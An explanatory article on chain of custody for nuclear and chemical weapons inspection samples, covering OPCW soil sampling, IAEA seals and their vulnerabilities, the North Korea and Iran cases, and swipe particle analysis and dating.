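# Chain of custody for samples in nuclear and chemical weapons inspections, and its counterpart for AI verification data

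## What chain of custody must prove about an inspection sample

Chain of custody is the unbroken record of who held a sample, where and in what condition, from its collection to the laboratory result. Courts use it in criminal cases, and international inspectors apply it to the dust, soil, liquids and blood that may show whether a government has broken a treaty on nuclear or chemical weapons. Similarly, anyone who checks a claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) model using its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its training logs has to know that the files are the original ones.

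Two organisations do most nuclear and chemical weapons inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire them. Those states must also accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that check whether they have diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to use chemical weapons and to destroy any they own. In both systems, a state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find.

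Samples matter most where a declaration leaves something out. According to the IAEA, its inspectors could not collect conventional samples at a bombed nuclear site in Iraq in the 1990s, so they wiped the debris with cotton towels. Laboratory analysis of such swipes and other samples then played a key part in exposing an Iraqi weapons programme that earlier inspections had missed, according to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, a 1995 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment. Swipe cloths are now standard equipment for picking up microscopic particles from surfaces, and the instruments that examine them can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium.

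Traces that small can lead to a state being found in breach, though usually indirectly. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. A Reuters dispatch in Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), attributes the finding to Iran's failure to explain uranium particles at sites it had not declared. The Board itself cited Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, wording the IAEA (2026) repeated a year later. The particles raised a question that Iran had to answer, and the Board condemned the lack of an answer rather than the particles themselves. If Iran had been able to show that the particles came from somewhere else, the question would have been much less serious. Such findings are rare. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted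 six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year.

### One sample, from the drain to the report

Suppose an OPCW team visits a declared chemical plant and wants soil from under a drain behind a workshop. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, usually called the Verification Annex, gives the general rules for such a visit.

The record has to start with the empty jars, because a trace of nerve agent already in a jar would contaminate the sample and make its analysis unreliable. The OPCW keeps its equipment in its own custody, protects it against alteration and attaches documents that authenticate it. At the border, host officials may check each item and exclude anything that lacks those documents or does not match the approved description.

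A representative of the plant or the host state normally takes the soil at the drain, at the inspectors' request and in their presence. The inspectors may take it themselves only if both sides agreed beforehand. The host may watch everything the inspectors do. An inspector fills in a collection form with the place, the time, the container number and the names of those present. Host representatives take photographs at the inspectors' request, and each side keeps a copy.

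Next the team divides the soil, usually 250 grams, into eight portions, according to a poster by the OPCW's laboratory from about 2014. One portion goes to the inspected state, two are for on-site analysis, and the team sets aside five in case the soil has to go to laboratories abroad. The team closes the containers for those five with tamper-indicating seals, which leave evidence of opening but do not prevent it, and an inspector writes the seal numbers on the form.

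Before the inspectors leave, they give the host their preliminary findings in writing, with a list of every sample they are taking. The team leader signs the document and the host's representative countersigns it. The countersignature means only that the representative has taken notice of the contents, but it makes it harder for the host to claim later that a listed sample never came from the plant.

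The soil has protection close to that of diplomatic papers during the journey. It is inviolable, and customs officers may not charge duty on it, either in the host state or in any country the team passes through. Each person who takes over the package signs for it and records the date and the condition of the seal. The OPCW's Director-General is responsible for the security of the samples and chooses at least two designated laboratories to analyse them. These are national laboratories that the OPCW has approved for this work after proficiency tests. They report their results and return any unused soil, which the OPCW's staff must account for.

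The chain of custody ends with the inspection report. The inspected state receives it at once, and any written comments the state makes right away are annexed to it. The final report includes the laboratory results, with details of the equipment and methods used. If the findings leave doubts, the Director-General asks the state to clarify and, if doubts remain, informs the OPCW's governing council.

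Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes a similar route for an IAEA swipe. The inspector puts each cloth into its own plastic bag and packs the bags with their paperwork in a larger one. When the sample arrives, laboratory staff replace its identity with a code before they distribute it for analysis. Custody can also continue after the result. UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, guidance from the UN's disarmament office for investigations under the Secretary-General, continues the procedures until the sample is destroyed. That makes sense for any portion a laboratory might have to reopen in a dispute.

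### Split, duplicate, quality-control and background samples

The eight portions of soil are an example of a split sample, which is one collected sample divided into portions for different laboratories or parties. If two laboratories find the same compound in their portions, a mistake at one of them is unlikely to explain the result. Splitting does not reveal contamination that was already in the soil when the team divided it, such as dirt from the trowel, because both laboratories would find it.

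A duplicate sample is a second sample taken at the same place and time as the first. It guards against contamination from a dirty trowel, provided that the team uses a clean one for the duplicate. But soil from two scoops a few inches apart can really differ in composition, so a mismatch between duplicates is weaker evidence of error than a mismatch between portions of well-mixed soil. The Verification Annex lets the host either keep a portion of each sample or take a duplicate, and a host that expects a dispute over the laboratory work would do better to keep a portion.

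The OPCW's scientific advisers warn that a chemical present only in traces can stick to the walls of its container during long storage. A later analysis may then find nothing. A clean result from a portion that a state has kept for years therefore does not refute the original result, at least where the first laboratories reported only traces.

Quality-control samples test the laboratory. The sender knows what they contain. Clean samples test whether the laboratory reports chemicals that are absent, and samples "spiked" with a particular substance test whether it misses chemicals that are present. The test is "blind" if the laboratory cannot tell the control from a real sample. Blinding matters because analysts may take more care when they know they are being tested. Laboratories also run controls openly to check their instruments. The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by a working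 group of scientific advisers, describes a mixture of 27 chemicals for that purpose. Such a mixture can show that the instrument works, but it does not guard against an analyst who wants a particular answer.

A background sample is collected away from the suspect spot to show what is normally present. If soil from the far side of the plant contains the same compound as the soil under the drain, finding it under the drain is much weaker evidence. *Chemical Forensics* calls for background samples for another reason: the surrounding material can change the level of the impurities that chemists use to trace where an agent came from.

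### Four ways to contest a result

A government can contest a finding in four ways. It can say that the sample did not come from the stated place, that someone altered, swapped or planted it, or that the laboratory erred or was biased. It can also accept the laboratory's result but offer an innocent explanation for it.

The collection form, the photographs and the countersigned list are the main evidence in a dispute over where a sample was taken. This evidence is strong when the host's own representative collected the sample, and much weaker when the inspectors never reached the site.

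Inspectors can answer a charge of tampering with the seals, the signatures at each handover and the legal protection of the package. The host's portion provides a further check, because anyone who swapped the soil on its way to the laboratory would leave the host still holding the original. But if the two portions disagree, the host had as much opportunity to tamper with its jar as the OPCW had with the others, so the comparison is most convincing when both sides have sealed the host's jar.

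Any complaint about a laboratory must account for the evidence from split samples, blind controls and coded labels. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* also describes regular proficiency tests, which cover the handling of custody as well as chemistry; a laboratory that performs badly can lose its designation. Bias is harder to disprove than error. The OPCW does not publish which laboratories worked on which samples, and says this confidentiality protects their independence. A distrustful government may suspect that it hides bias, because the published record does not show whether both laboratories belong to its adversaries. The final report partly makes up for this by describing the methods used, so other chemists can at least judge whether the work supports the conclusion.

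Chain of custody does not help rebut an innocent explanation for what a sample contains, because a state that offers one has usually accepted that the sample is genuine. The dispute is then about the history of the site, and the relevant evidence includes background samples, the state's declarations, its trade records and interviews with people who worked there.

Someone can plant evidence before or after a sample is collected. A sound custody record can rule out a later addition to the jar, but it cannot rule out that someone emptied a vial at the drain the night before. The team would seal and sign for the planted trace like any other, and two honest laboratories would agree on what it was. The sensitivity of modern analysis makes this problem worse. Swipe samples work because cleaning never removes every speck, as the head of the IAEA's swipe laboratory explains using the example of a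 kitchen. But a speck too small for a guilty state to remove is also small enough for someone else to bring in, perhaps unknowingly on a shoe.

The gap before collection is widest after an attack. National emergency services normally reach the scene first, and *Chemical Forensics* warns that their work may alter it irreversibly. Sometimes inspectors receive samples that other people collected. The interim report by the OPCW (2018) on an alleged attack in Douma, Syria, separates the environmental samples that its team collected there, with Syrian officials present, from those it "gathered or received" in a neighbouring country. The inspectors' custody of a sample they receive starts at the handover, and the record of its earlier history depends on the statements and documents of the person who brought it. UNODA's guidance gives investigators three options for samples that others took earlier: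 accept the existing analysis, test the samples again or take new ones. Only new samples give investigators a record that starts at the site, but the substance may have gone by the time they collect them.

OPCW advisers use "provenancing" for the wider task of establishing the chronology of an item's ownership, custody or location, which can begin before inspectors arrive. Provenancing needs other kinds of evidence than chain of custody does. Arms Control Law's *Investigation of alleged CW use in Syria* reproduces a list of what would have let an OPCW mission there reach firmer conclusions, including video of the incident, a visit to the site, samples taken promptly from patients, remnants of munitions and background samples. Faking several of these so that they agreed with one another would be difficult. Agreement between them therefore makes forgery less likely but doesn't rule it out,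 and a state can always reply that its enemies are capable of it.

### Findings go to governments

The reply goes to a body of member states rather than a judge. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that, under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which decides whether to make a formal finding. The Board has 35 member states with one vote each, and under the Statute it decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 member states. The OPCW's published text of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires two thirds of all Council members to approve decisions on matters of substance, which means 28 votes regardless of attendance. Either body can take a case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

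On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Under a rule like the OPCW's, the resolution would have needed 24 of the Board's 35 votes and failed by one. Iran called the resolution political. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a joint statement by Iran, Russia and China, which said the decision "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Since Russia and China both hold vetoes, the Security Council is unlikely to act.

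A custody record can matter to undecided governments, and it limits what the others can say in public without looking foolish, but it would not have changed the vote of a government that had already decided on other grounds. A court can settle a dispute over a sample by ruling it inadmissible or ordering an expert to answer questions. On the Board or the Council, a delegate who wants to reject a finding needs only a doubt that sounds reasonable, and can raise it again at the next meeting. This is probably part of why the chemical weapons rules give the accused state such a large role in collecting the evidence against it. A government whose own official dug up the soil, kept a portion and countersigned the list can still deny the result, but it will find it hard to deny where the soil came from.

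## How seals show that a container was opened

The seal on a jar of soil has to last only until a laboratory opens the jar, but most IAEA seals stay in place much longer. Inspectors measure a batch of nuclear material, close the container, fix a seal to it and leave, sometimes for years. If the seal is intact when they return, they can rely on the old measurement instead of opening the container and measuring the material again. The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for unbroken assurance, from seals, cameras and visits, that nobody has moved or changed material since inspectors verified it.

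A seal must have an identity that is hard to copy, because otherwise someone could cut it off, open the container and fit a replica. It must also change permanently when opened, because otherwise someone could remove it and put the same seal back. Even a perfect seal protects only one closure. It stays intact if someone cuts through the back of the container, so inspectors also have to check the walls, welds and hinges.

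The IAEA may apply seals only if the state has agreed and the detailed arrangements for the site specify them, according to *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), a chapter on the website of Europe's safeguards research association.

### The IAEA's main types

The metal cap seal, which dates from the 1960s, is a copper and brass device about the size of a coin. The inspector threads a wire through the closure of the container, brings the ends together inside the base of the seal and snaps a double copper cap onto the base. According to the IAEA, the cap and the base have unique markings on the inside. Staff keep images of these markings, taken before the seal went out. On the next visit, the inspector checks the wire and the seal, cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one to headquarters in Vienna, where staff open it and compare the markings with the images.

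This is cheap and simple, and Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that other treaty inspectorates use the same seal. But the result arrives after the inspector has left the site. If the marks don't match, the container has been without its original seal for an unknown time, and the host has had more weeks to remove evidence. The used seal also needs its own chain of custody on the way to Vienna, since a swap during the journey would look the same as tampering at the plant.

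A fibre-optic seal avoids the delay because the inspector can check it on the spot. Its loop is a bundle of thin plastic fibres instead of a wire. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade inside it cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone into the bundle then comes out as a pattern of bright and dark dots that is hard to reproduce. The inspector photographs the pattern, then photographs it again on the next visit and compares the two images.

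Electronic seals send light through a fibre loop and log the date and time whenever someone opens or closes it. An operator who needs to move a fuel container can open the loop without waiting for an inspector, who later checks that the log matches the operator's account. Inspectors read the log on site, and some systems send it to headquarters. The IAEA is replacing its older electronic seal with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. The new seal uses asymmetric cryptography to sign its records with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The same technique protects digital files. By mid-2025, the new seal was in use at eight facilities in four states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

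The field-verifiable passive (unpowered) seal is gradually replacing the metal cap. It keeps the simplicity of the old seal, but inspectors can check it in place with a handheld device, without sending it to Vienna. An inspector who finds a problem can question the operator and measure the material again that day. The IAEA expects the new seal to reduce returns to headquarters but not end them.

In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals on nuclear material, critical parts of plants and its own equipment, or about eight for each of its 3,136 field verifications that year. Most seals are simple, passive (unpowered) ones. Wagman's *Field verifiable passive seals* reports that over 17,000 of these were verified in 2021. Around 2006 the IAEA applied some 30,000 passive seals and about 2,000 powered ones a year. Those earlier figures count seals applied rather than verified, so they don't show that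 seal use has fallen.

### Seals on chemical samples and equipment

OPCW seals stay in place for less time, but more people handle them. Inspectors seal both the sample containers and the transport box that holds them. The OPCW has secured the box with fibre-optic seals, which the recipient can compare with a photograph taken at the start. If a cargo handler accidentally breaks the outer seal in transit but the inner seals are intact, the laboratory can record the damage and still use the sample.

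Seals also protect the OPCW's equipment, including the empty jars and the instruments for on-site analysis, when the team has to leave it overnight. The Verification Annex also allowed inspectors to install agreed seals at chemical weapons depots, which would show if anyone removed munitions while the team was still counting them.

### How well seals resist tampering

Anyone with wire cutters can break a seal, but defeating one means opening and reclosing it, or replacing it, without the inspector noticing. In the 1990s the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, led by Roger Johnston, studied 94 kinds of seal, both passive and electronic. Most were in wide use, some for critical purposes. The team found quick, cheap and low-tech ways to defeat all 94.

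That result doesn't apply directly to every seal on a cask of uranium. Many of the 94 were commercial products, and the IAEA has since replaced or improved some of its designs. The testers could also buy spare seals and practise on them, while someone at an inspected plant may have one chance at a seal that an inspector will later examine closely. But a government that wants a bomb has far more money and time than Johnston's team had. Johnston also stressed that procedure matters as much as hardware. An inspector who only checks that a seal is present will miss a good replica, even of an expensive seal.

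The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. This figure measures how rarely the equipment breaks down, and a reliable seal can still be easy to defeat.

Inspectorates therefore try not to depend on any single seal. One defence is to select visits and items at random, so that someone who has tampered with a seal cannot predict when it will next be checked. The IAEA describes better randomisation as a key part of making its inspections effective and affordable.

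Inspectors can also combine devices that fail in different ways. The IAEA's strictest arrangement, dual containment and surveillance, covers the same material with two independent systems, such as a seal on the lid and a camera on the room. To remove material unnoticed, someone would have to defeat both without leaving a mismatch between them. The IAEA had 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities in 2023, and in the year to June 2025 it approved a dual arrangement for a store in Brazil. At some large stores, the agency now uses a "laser curtain", which detects anyone entering a defined area, instead of sealing every cask. Five facilities in four states had one by the end of 2024.

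Sandia and Savannah River, two US national laboratories, built a seal with a body made of ceramic instead of metal because ceramic shatters rather than bends, and the fragments are very hard to put back together.

### North Korea, December 2002

All of these improvements make secret opening harder. They do nothing against a government that is willing to break the seals openly.

In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. The sealed items included about 8,000 used fuel rods, stored in a pond, that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The agreement broke down in late 2002. That December, North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, then began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras itself. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced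 its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. Later that year it said it had reprocessed all the rods, which means dissolving them to extract the plutonium. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

The seals worked in a narrow sense. The IAEA knew within days that North Korea had broken them, and no one could pass the removal off as an accident or a disputed laboratory result. Other governments had a clear warning nearly four years before the test, but they could no longer follow the material. Anna Erickson of the Georgia Institute of Technology explains that once a state breaks the seals or removes the cameras, the chain of verification ends, and so does confidence about what is happening inside the site.

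Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. Outsiders now rely on satellite images, traces of gases such as xenon in the air, and seismic waves from tests. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return as an aim. If inspectors do return, new seals could from then on protect whatever they find, but they would have to reconstruct the plutonium's earlier history from operating records, waste measurements and what North Korean staff were willing to tell them.

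### Iran since June 2025

Iran is a different case because nobody outside the country knows whether the seals are broken. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% or so used in weapons. If enriched further, it could be enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors had last checked the stockpile a few days before the war, according to the IAEA. They had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the rest was an estimate based on earlier production records.

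The bombing made inspections impossible, and the IAEA withdrew its staff by the end of June. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Even a short gap matters because, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency aims to detect within a month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. By late July the check was overdue. In November 2025 the IAEA declared that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the material at the damaged sites.

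Access improved briefly after an agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 set out inspection procedures. Inspectors reached several undamaged facilities, including the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where uranium from an older dispute is under IAEA seal. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board of Governors passed a resolution demanding information about the stockpile, but still allowed some visits. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged site that held nuclear material at least once, but none of the damaged ones.

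Iran argued that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable. This argument has some force for the weeks of bombing, when the IAEA itself judged the country too dangerous for its staff, but less for the calm months in between. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi replied that a state could not make its obligations conditional on the removal of threats. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. They resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr power plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

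The seals that matter most are probably in tunnels at Isfahan, where the IAEA believes Iran stored roughly 200 kilograms of its 60% enriched uranium. Grossi told the Associated Press in April 2026 that the agency could not confirm that either the uranium or the seals were still there. Satellite images are a poor substitute for checking the seals because they don't show what is inside the tunnels. Images from before the war show a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel, and in February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance.

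If inspectors reach the tunnels and find a broken seal, a blast or a rockfall could have broken it, or Iranian staff could have done so while moving the container to safety. On the first day of the war, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, and Grossi answered that Iran would have to declare any transfer. A broken seal would show that the container needed checking, but not who had opened it or why. The inspectors would have to find the containers, weigh them, measure the enrichment and compare the total with the June 2025 figure. If 30 kilograms were missing, Iran could say that the bombs had destroyed or scattered it, and nobody could rule that out without a long search of the rubble. Intact seals on undamaged containers would settle much more. If Iran knew they were there, its only apparent reason to delay showing them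 would be to use the uncertainty in negotiations.

Despite diplomatic efforts, inspectors still cannot enter the sites. In June 2026 Grossi said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). The Board's vote in September to report Iran to the Security Council did not change this. By November the IAEA was asking for "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Bushehr was again the only place inspected in the preceding quarter. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that, according to Grossi,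 no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out.

Inspectors have no seals to check at the new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have never measured or sealed anything there, so they have no verified starting point for tracing any uranium inside.

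## How the IAEA takes, codes and analyses swipe samples

Seals protect material that inspectors have already measured. To find uranium or plutonium that a state never declared, the IAEA uses swipe sampling, which it developed in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors there wiped towels over bombed equipment, and the towels picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*. David Donohue, then head of the agency's laboratory for swipe samples, told Reuters (2002) that the laboratory grew out of those inspections, which had shown the need for a way to detect secret activities.

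The method rests on the premise that every nuclear process leaks a little material, however tight the equipment. The IAEA tested this in field trials at 12 facilities, and its Board approved the method in 1995. *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, by Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, reviews the first five years. Inspectors began in January 1996 with enrichment plants and hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle intensely radioactive material by remote control. At each site they first recorded a baseline of the traces left by past and current work. Swipes became part of routine inspections in 1998, and by mid-2001 inspectors had taken about 2,000 of them at just over 100 facilities.

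The IAEA compares later samples with both the baseline and the state's declaration, so a mistake in the baseline can affect later evaluations. The agency discusses the baseline results with the state and may revise its evaluation if the state supplies new information. If the agency accepts a false but plausible explanation at that stage, a suspicious trace could look normal for years.

### From the clean room to the code

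Staff at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, pack the sampling kits in a clean room with filtered air. The standard kit that Kuhn and colleagues describe is for one sample and comes with an identification number. It contains seven cotton cloths in separate bags, larger outer bags, labels, two pairs of clean-room gloves, a collection form and a pen. The cloths are about 10 centimetres square, and the cotton contains very little uranium of its own. Inspectors open the sealed kit only at the place they are about to sample.

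An inspector who visited an enrichment plant in another country last week may still have dust from it on their clothes. The sampling equipment therefore includes what Wagman calls pre-inspection check samples. Before sampling the site, the inspector swipes their own clothing and gear so that the laboratory can compare the result with the site swipes. If both contain the same unusual uranium, the inspector may have brought it in, and the agency has a poor case against the state. A clean check swipe strengthens the agency's case but doesn't prove it, because the swipe can miss particles on the inspector, such as a speck in the seam of a shoe.

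The inspector then wipes the chosen surfaces and puts each cloth back into its own bag. In the early years inspectors took many samples at single points. By 2001 they mostly took composite samples, each from a larger area, which reduced the laboratories' work. Kuhn and colleagues considered composite sampling no less sensitive, but it records location less precisely. A composite sample of a whole room is of little use in a dispute over whether a particle lay on a centrifuge or on the floor beside it. Hot cells need a different kit, with small cellulose wipes in plastic bottles that fit the plant's pneumatic tubes, and lead pots to shield the samples on the way out.

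Inspectors carry the bags to Seibersdorf by hand or send them by secure transport. Staff there screen each sample before it is opened for detailed work. Gamma spectrometry identifies radioactive elements by the energy of the gamma rays they emit. X-ray fluorescence makes atoms on the cloth emit X-rays, which reveal small amounts of uranium. IAEA photographs (2002) show a technician preparing a sample for this test after inspectors had returned to Iraq. Screening helps the agency decide which analyses to order and keeps heavily contaminated cloths away from instruments built to find a few billion atoms.

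*The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, by Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue, describes how the agency's Department of Safeguards gives every sample a new number on arrival and codes it so that the analysts do not know its country or facility. The list that connects the old numbers with the new ones is part of the chain of custody. If a clerk swapped two entries, the results for one state's uranium would be recorded in another state's file, and no laboratory could notice, because each would have correctly analysed the cloth it received. A result that conflicted with a site's baseline, or new samples from the site, might reveal the swap.

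### What one particle can reveal

Uranium has several isotopes, which behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ in mass. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. It leaves behind depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

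Laboratories usually measure these proportions by both bulk and particle analysis. Bulk analysis gives the average for everything on a cloth, while particle analysis measures single specks and takes far more searching. For particle analysis, analysts first transfer dust from the cloth to a small flat disc. In a secondary ion mass spectrometer, a beam of charged atoms strikes the disc and knocks atoms out of the particles. A magnet bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply than those of heavier atoms, and detectors count each isotope separately. A fast scan finds the particles that contain uranium, and the analyst then measures the interesting ones for longer. *Secondary Ion Mass Spectral Imaging of Metals and Alloys*, a review of the technique, describes a test in which Varga and colleagues used it on a mixture of particles with various enrichments, and the automatic scan found about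 2,200 particles.

The IAEA put its own large instrument of this type into service in 2011. Some laboratories use an older method, in which they irradiate the dust with neutrons so that particles rich in uranium-235 leave tracks in a plastic film. An analyst then picks out those particles and measures them one by one.

A sphere of uranium oxide one micrometre across, perhaps a seventieth of the width of a human hair, holds about five trillionths of a gram of uranium, or some 13 billion atoms. The IAEA's detection limit of less than a trillionth of a gram corresponds to a sphere a little over half a micrometre wide. The precision of an isotope measurement depends on how many atoms the detector counts. *Isotopic ratios of uranium and caesium in spherical radioactive caesium-bearing microparticles*, a study of dust from the Fukushima reactor accident, reports uranium-235 counts that were typically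 several hundred per particle. With 400 counts the random error is about 5%, so the analyst can easily tell natural uranium from reactor fuel, but not fuel enriched to 4.0% from fuel enriched to 4.1%.

Suppose a plant has declared that it never enriches uranium above 5%. A swipe from its centrifuge hall carries 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, of which 999 contain 4% uranium-235 and one contains 60%. Bulk analysis would measure the average, 4.06%, which gives no reason for concern. Particle analysis could find the 60% particle. If the detector counts 10,000 atoms of uranium-235 and 6,667 of uranium-238 from it, the enrichment is 60%, with a random error of about 0.4 percentage points. No mixture of materials enriched to 5% or less can produce that figure, because a mixture can't be more enriched than its most enriched component. If a grain of ordinary uranium were stuck to the particle,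 the particle's true enrichment would be even higher than the measured value.

The particle would prove that uranium enriched to at least about 60% had existed somewhere and that a trace of it had reached the hall. The plant might not have made it, and there might not have been enough of it to weigh. Centrifuges can briefly overshoot their target enrichment, which was roughly Iran's explanation when inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at its Fordow plant in 2023. Second-hand equipment can also bring in dust from its previous owner.

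Other isotopes help to choose between such explanations. Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature and forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, so a clear signal means that some of the uranium has been in a reactor. An atom of uranium-235 with a hydrogen atom attached weighs almost the same as one of uranium-236, so analysts have to estimate and subtract that contribution. Uranium-232 is another sign of a reactor. Zsigrai, Nguyen and Berlizov (2015), in *Gamma-spectrometric determination of 232U in uranium-bearing materials*, showed that its ratio to uranium-235 can distinguish reprocessed uranium, which is recovered from used fuel, from material that was only contaminated with it. However, they worked with larger items, and a single speck holds far too few atoms of uranium-232 for this method. In plutonium, the share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in a reactor, so a low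 share suggests short irradiation, as is used to make plutonium for weapons.

A particle's form matters most when its isotopic composition is natural. Laboratories examine the particle under a scanning electron microscope, which can also identify the elements present. Ore dust contains other minerals that refined uranium lacks. Fluorine points to uranium hexafluoride, the gas used for enrichment, which reacts with damp air when it leaks. Uranium is called anthropogenic if its form shows that people processed it chemically, whether or not they enriched it. The uranium found at Dair Alzour, which Syria attributed to Israeli missiles, was anthropogenic. Interpreting form requires more judgement than measuring an isotope ratio, and the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists recognising anthropogenic particles among the skills for which the agency wants outside help.

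### Dating a particle

A state may admit that a particle is highly enriched but say that it arrived decades ago on imported machinery. Inspectors could test that claim by determining when the uranium was last purified. Purification removes thorium-230, which then slowly builds up again as uranium-234, a rare isotope, decays into it with a half-life of about 245,000 years. Over the first few decades, the ratio of thorium-230 to uranium-234 atoms is close to 0.0000028 times the number of years since purification. After 20 years, there is one thorium-230 atom for roughly 18,000 uranium-234 atoms.

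That is plenty for dating a large piece of metal. *Basic characterization of highly enriched uranium by gamma spectrometry* (Nguyen and Zsigrai, 2008) describes how to date bulk samples from their radiation, without dissolving them. Particles are much harder to date because they contain so little thorium. A one-micrometre particle of weapons-grade uranium, in which about 1% of the atoms are uranium-234, contains around 7,000 atoms of thorium-230 after 20 years. If the instrument counts one in a hundred of them, the analyst gets 70 counts, and the estimated age has a random error of about two and a half years either way. A natural uranium particle of the same size and age contains about 40 thorium-230 atoms, and the same instrument would probably count none.

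The measured age can also be wrong in ways that better counting does not correct. Thorium left behind by poor purification makes a particle look too old, and so does a fragment of older uranium stuck to it. Even a correct date shows only when the uranium was purified, not when the dust landed. If a state says its contamination came from machines that arrived in 1995, a particle purified in 2005 contradicts that claim. A particle purified in 1985 is consistent with the claim, but equally consistent with secret domestic work in the 1980s.

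In August 2025 the IAEA reported that its laboratory and others were still developing methods for dating uranium particles. Five months later the agency listed the dating of uranium and plutonium in environmental samples among its 17 highest priorities for outside support. Plutonium dating relies on faster decay, since plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years.

### Checking the laboratories

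Along with the real swipes, the IAEA sends laboratories blind quality-control samples, which can be clean cloths or ones spiked with known particles. A laboratory that reports enriched uranium on a clean cloth has probably contaminated it, perhaps with dust from an earlier sample, or confused it with another. A laboratory could pass either test and fail the other, because one that contaminates its samples may still measure particles accurately, and one that keeps them clean may still overlook the one particle that matters.

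The controls have to look like real samples, because a cloth with identical round particles on otherwise clean cotton would be easy to recognise as a control. Good controls are difficult to make. They need ordinary dust, particles of various sizes and a few rare particles that are hard to find, and someone has to know exactly what is in them. The IAEA's highest priorities for 2026 include quality control for particle analysis, with certified reference materials, which suggests that the current supply is inadequate.

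The IAEA also runs regular comparison exercises for all the main techniques, in which several laboratories measure the same material. Its 2025 report to member states gives no scores, so a government accused because of a particle cannot look up how often the laboratories have reported one that was not there. Published studies partly fill this gap. The review that describes Varga's test also summarises a comparison by Jovanovic and colleagues, who used three large ion instruments to examine two uranium oxide pellets with similar average compositions but different distributions of isotopes inside. All three instruments gave similar results and showed that one pellet was a blend of low-enriched and depleted uranium. The European Commission's research centre in Geel, Belgium, has published results from open exercises with uranium particles, called NUSIMEP. Both kinds of study are evidence that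 good laboratories can measure a particle correctly once they have found it. They are weaker evidence about routine work, because the participants knew they were being compared.

Each kit holds several cloths, so the agency can send some to different laboratories and keep others in its archive at Seibersdorf. These replicates are more like duplicate samples than split ones, because each cloth touched the surface separately. This matters when particles are rare. If the cloths from one spot pick up an average of one highly enriched particle each, about 37% of them will carry none by chance, so a second laboratory that finds nothing on its cloth has not refuted the first. Bulk results should agree more closely, at least when the inspector wiped evenly and the dust was plentiful.

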